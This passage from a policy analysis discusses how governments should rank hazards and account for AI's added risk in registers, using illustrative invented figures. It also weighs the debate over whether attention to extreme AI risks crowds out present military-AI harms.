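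The typical toll also leaves out rare events that are much worse. If one event in ten reached the worst case, the average nuclear strike would kill 0.9 × 2 million + 0.1 × 100 million = 11.8 million people, or an expected 1,180 a year. Expected annual deaths from epidemics and heatwaves would rise to 2,900 and 950. The nuclear strike would then rank above the heatwave, even with the same probabilities.

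Even a correct ranking of hazards is not enough to decide where to spend money. Suppose £10 million could either reduce heatwave deaths by a tenth or pay for a hotline and joint exercises that halve the chance of the nuclear strike. Using the original figures, the first option would save 50 expected lives a year and the second would save 100, although the nuclear strike ranks last. A ministry should therefore rank the measures it could take, and use the list of hazards only to decide where to look for measures.

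### Why AI should not simply get its own row

Much of the harm from AI would come through other hazards already being ranked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) says that AI exacerbates existing risks, including cyberattacks and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. The federation's *Converging Risks* describes how AI changes the way global risks emerge, spread and interact. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* (2025) treats AI, along with cyber operations, space and disinformation, as making escalation between states harder to predict.

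Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.20 per cent without AI in warning and command systems and 0.25 per cent with it. If AI is in use, the correct total for a risk register is 0.25 per cent. A register might count the added risk twice by listing nuclear war at 0.25 per cent and AI in a separate row at 0.05 per cent, for a total of 0.30 per cent. Another might leave out the added risk by taking 0.20 per cent from older studies and covering AI in a separate document without numbers.

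The remedy is to estimate each hazard with and without AI. The figures in this table are again invented:

| Hazard | Chance per year without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.20% | 0.25% | +0.05 points |
| Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 1.0% | 1.3% | +0.3 points |
| Mistaken air strike on an aid convoy | 30% | 24% | −6 points |
| Permanent loss of control over AI | 0% | 0.1% | +0.1 points |

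The difference can be negative, for example if software recognises the convoy's markings. A single row called "AI" could not show such benefits. Only the last hazard needs its own row, because it could not happen without AI. A full comparison would also include the difference in the number of deaths, since AI might make an epidemic more likely but also speed up the search for a vaccine.

It is more useful to compare a hazard with and without a specific measure, such as a ban on AI in nuclear warning systems, than with and without AI, because no government can choose a world in which AI does not exist. The difference in risk then shows what the ban would achieve. Williams, Righetti and colleagues came close to this when they asked for forecasts of epidemic risk both with and without safeguards.

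Causes of a risk can also multiply each other's effects, which makes it misleading to assign each a share. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 1 per cent, either AI or cheap synthetic DNA alone would double it, and both together would raise it to 4 per cent. With both present, removing either one would lower the risk by 2 percentage points. Those reductions add up to 4 points, but the two causes together added only 3. A report that attributes a percentage of a risk to AI should therefore state what it assumes about the other causes.

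Whenever UK officials update the government's risk register, those responsible for each acute risk must provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks make it worse. The government's guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and accessible to less skilled attackers. It doesn't give before-and-after figures, so readers can't tell whether AI moved any risk to a different square of the risk matrix. Publishing each risk's score with and without the effect of AI would solve this, at least for risks that are not secret.

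### Does attention to extreme risks come at the expense of present harms?

The World Internet Conference says that governments have to make trade-offs because resources and public attention are limited. Some critics believe governments have made the wrong ones. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the focus on whether chatbots could help build biological or nuclear weapons had pushed aside discussion of AI that armies already use for surveillance and targeting. In their view, these uses endanger civilians now, whereas the weapons scenarios are hypothetical.

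The scope of the main reports gives this argument some support. The two scientific panels discuss engineered pandemics but leave out military targeting, as a worst-case ranking would. A government that relied on these panels might pay for another laboratory trial with novices before it tested whether its own officers notice a wrong target. However, the exclusion is weak evidence of distraction, because the UN panel's mandate, at least, required it.

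Others reply that concern about one danger can increase concern about another. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, also helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about small autonomous drones that kill people. Stuart Russell, who appears in the film, has worked on both subjects for years. Some precautions also help with both dangers. For example, an army that records what its software showed an officer can use the records to investigate a bombed bakery or a false missile warning.

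International talks on military AI grew in the years when extreme risks received the most attention. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI 13 months after the Bletchley summit. This is evidence against the idea that concern about extreme risks blocked the talks, though they might still have gone faster without it.

The most direct evidence comes from three online experiments with 10,800 participants, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

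This is good evidence against crowding out in public opinion. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a ministry with 20 analysts has to divide them between the two subjects, whereas a person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. The immediate harms in the experiments were also mostly civilian, such as biased decisions. To test for crowding out in military policy, researchers could compare the staff, research grants and parliamentary hearings that governments devoted to extreme AI risks and to military targeting before and after 2023. If the same departments came to devote more to extreme risks and less to targeting, the critics would have a much stronger case.

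A ministry can act before that study is done by keeping two lists, one of expected deaths over the next two years and one of worst cases, each with its own budget. Mistaken strikes would then compete for money with other harms that are already happening, and a false nuclear warning would compete with pandemics.
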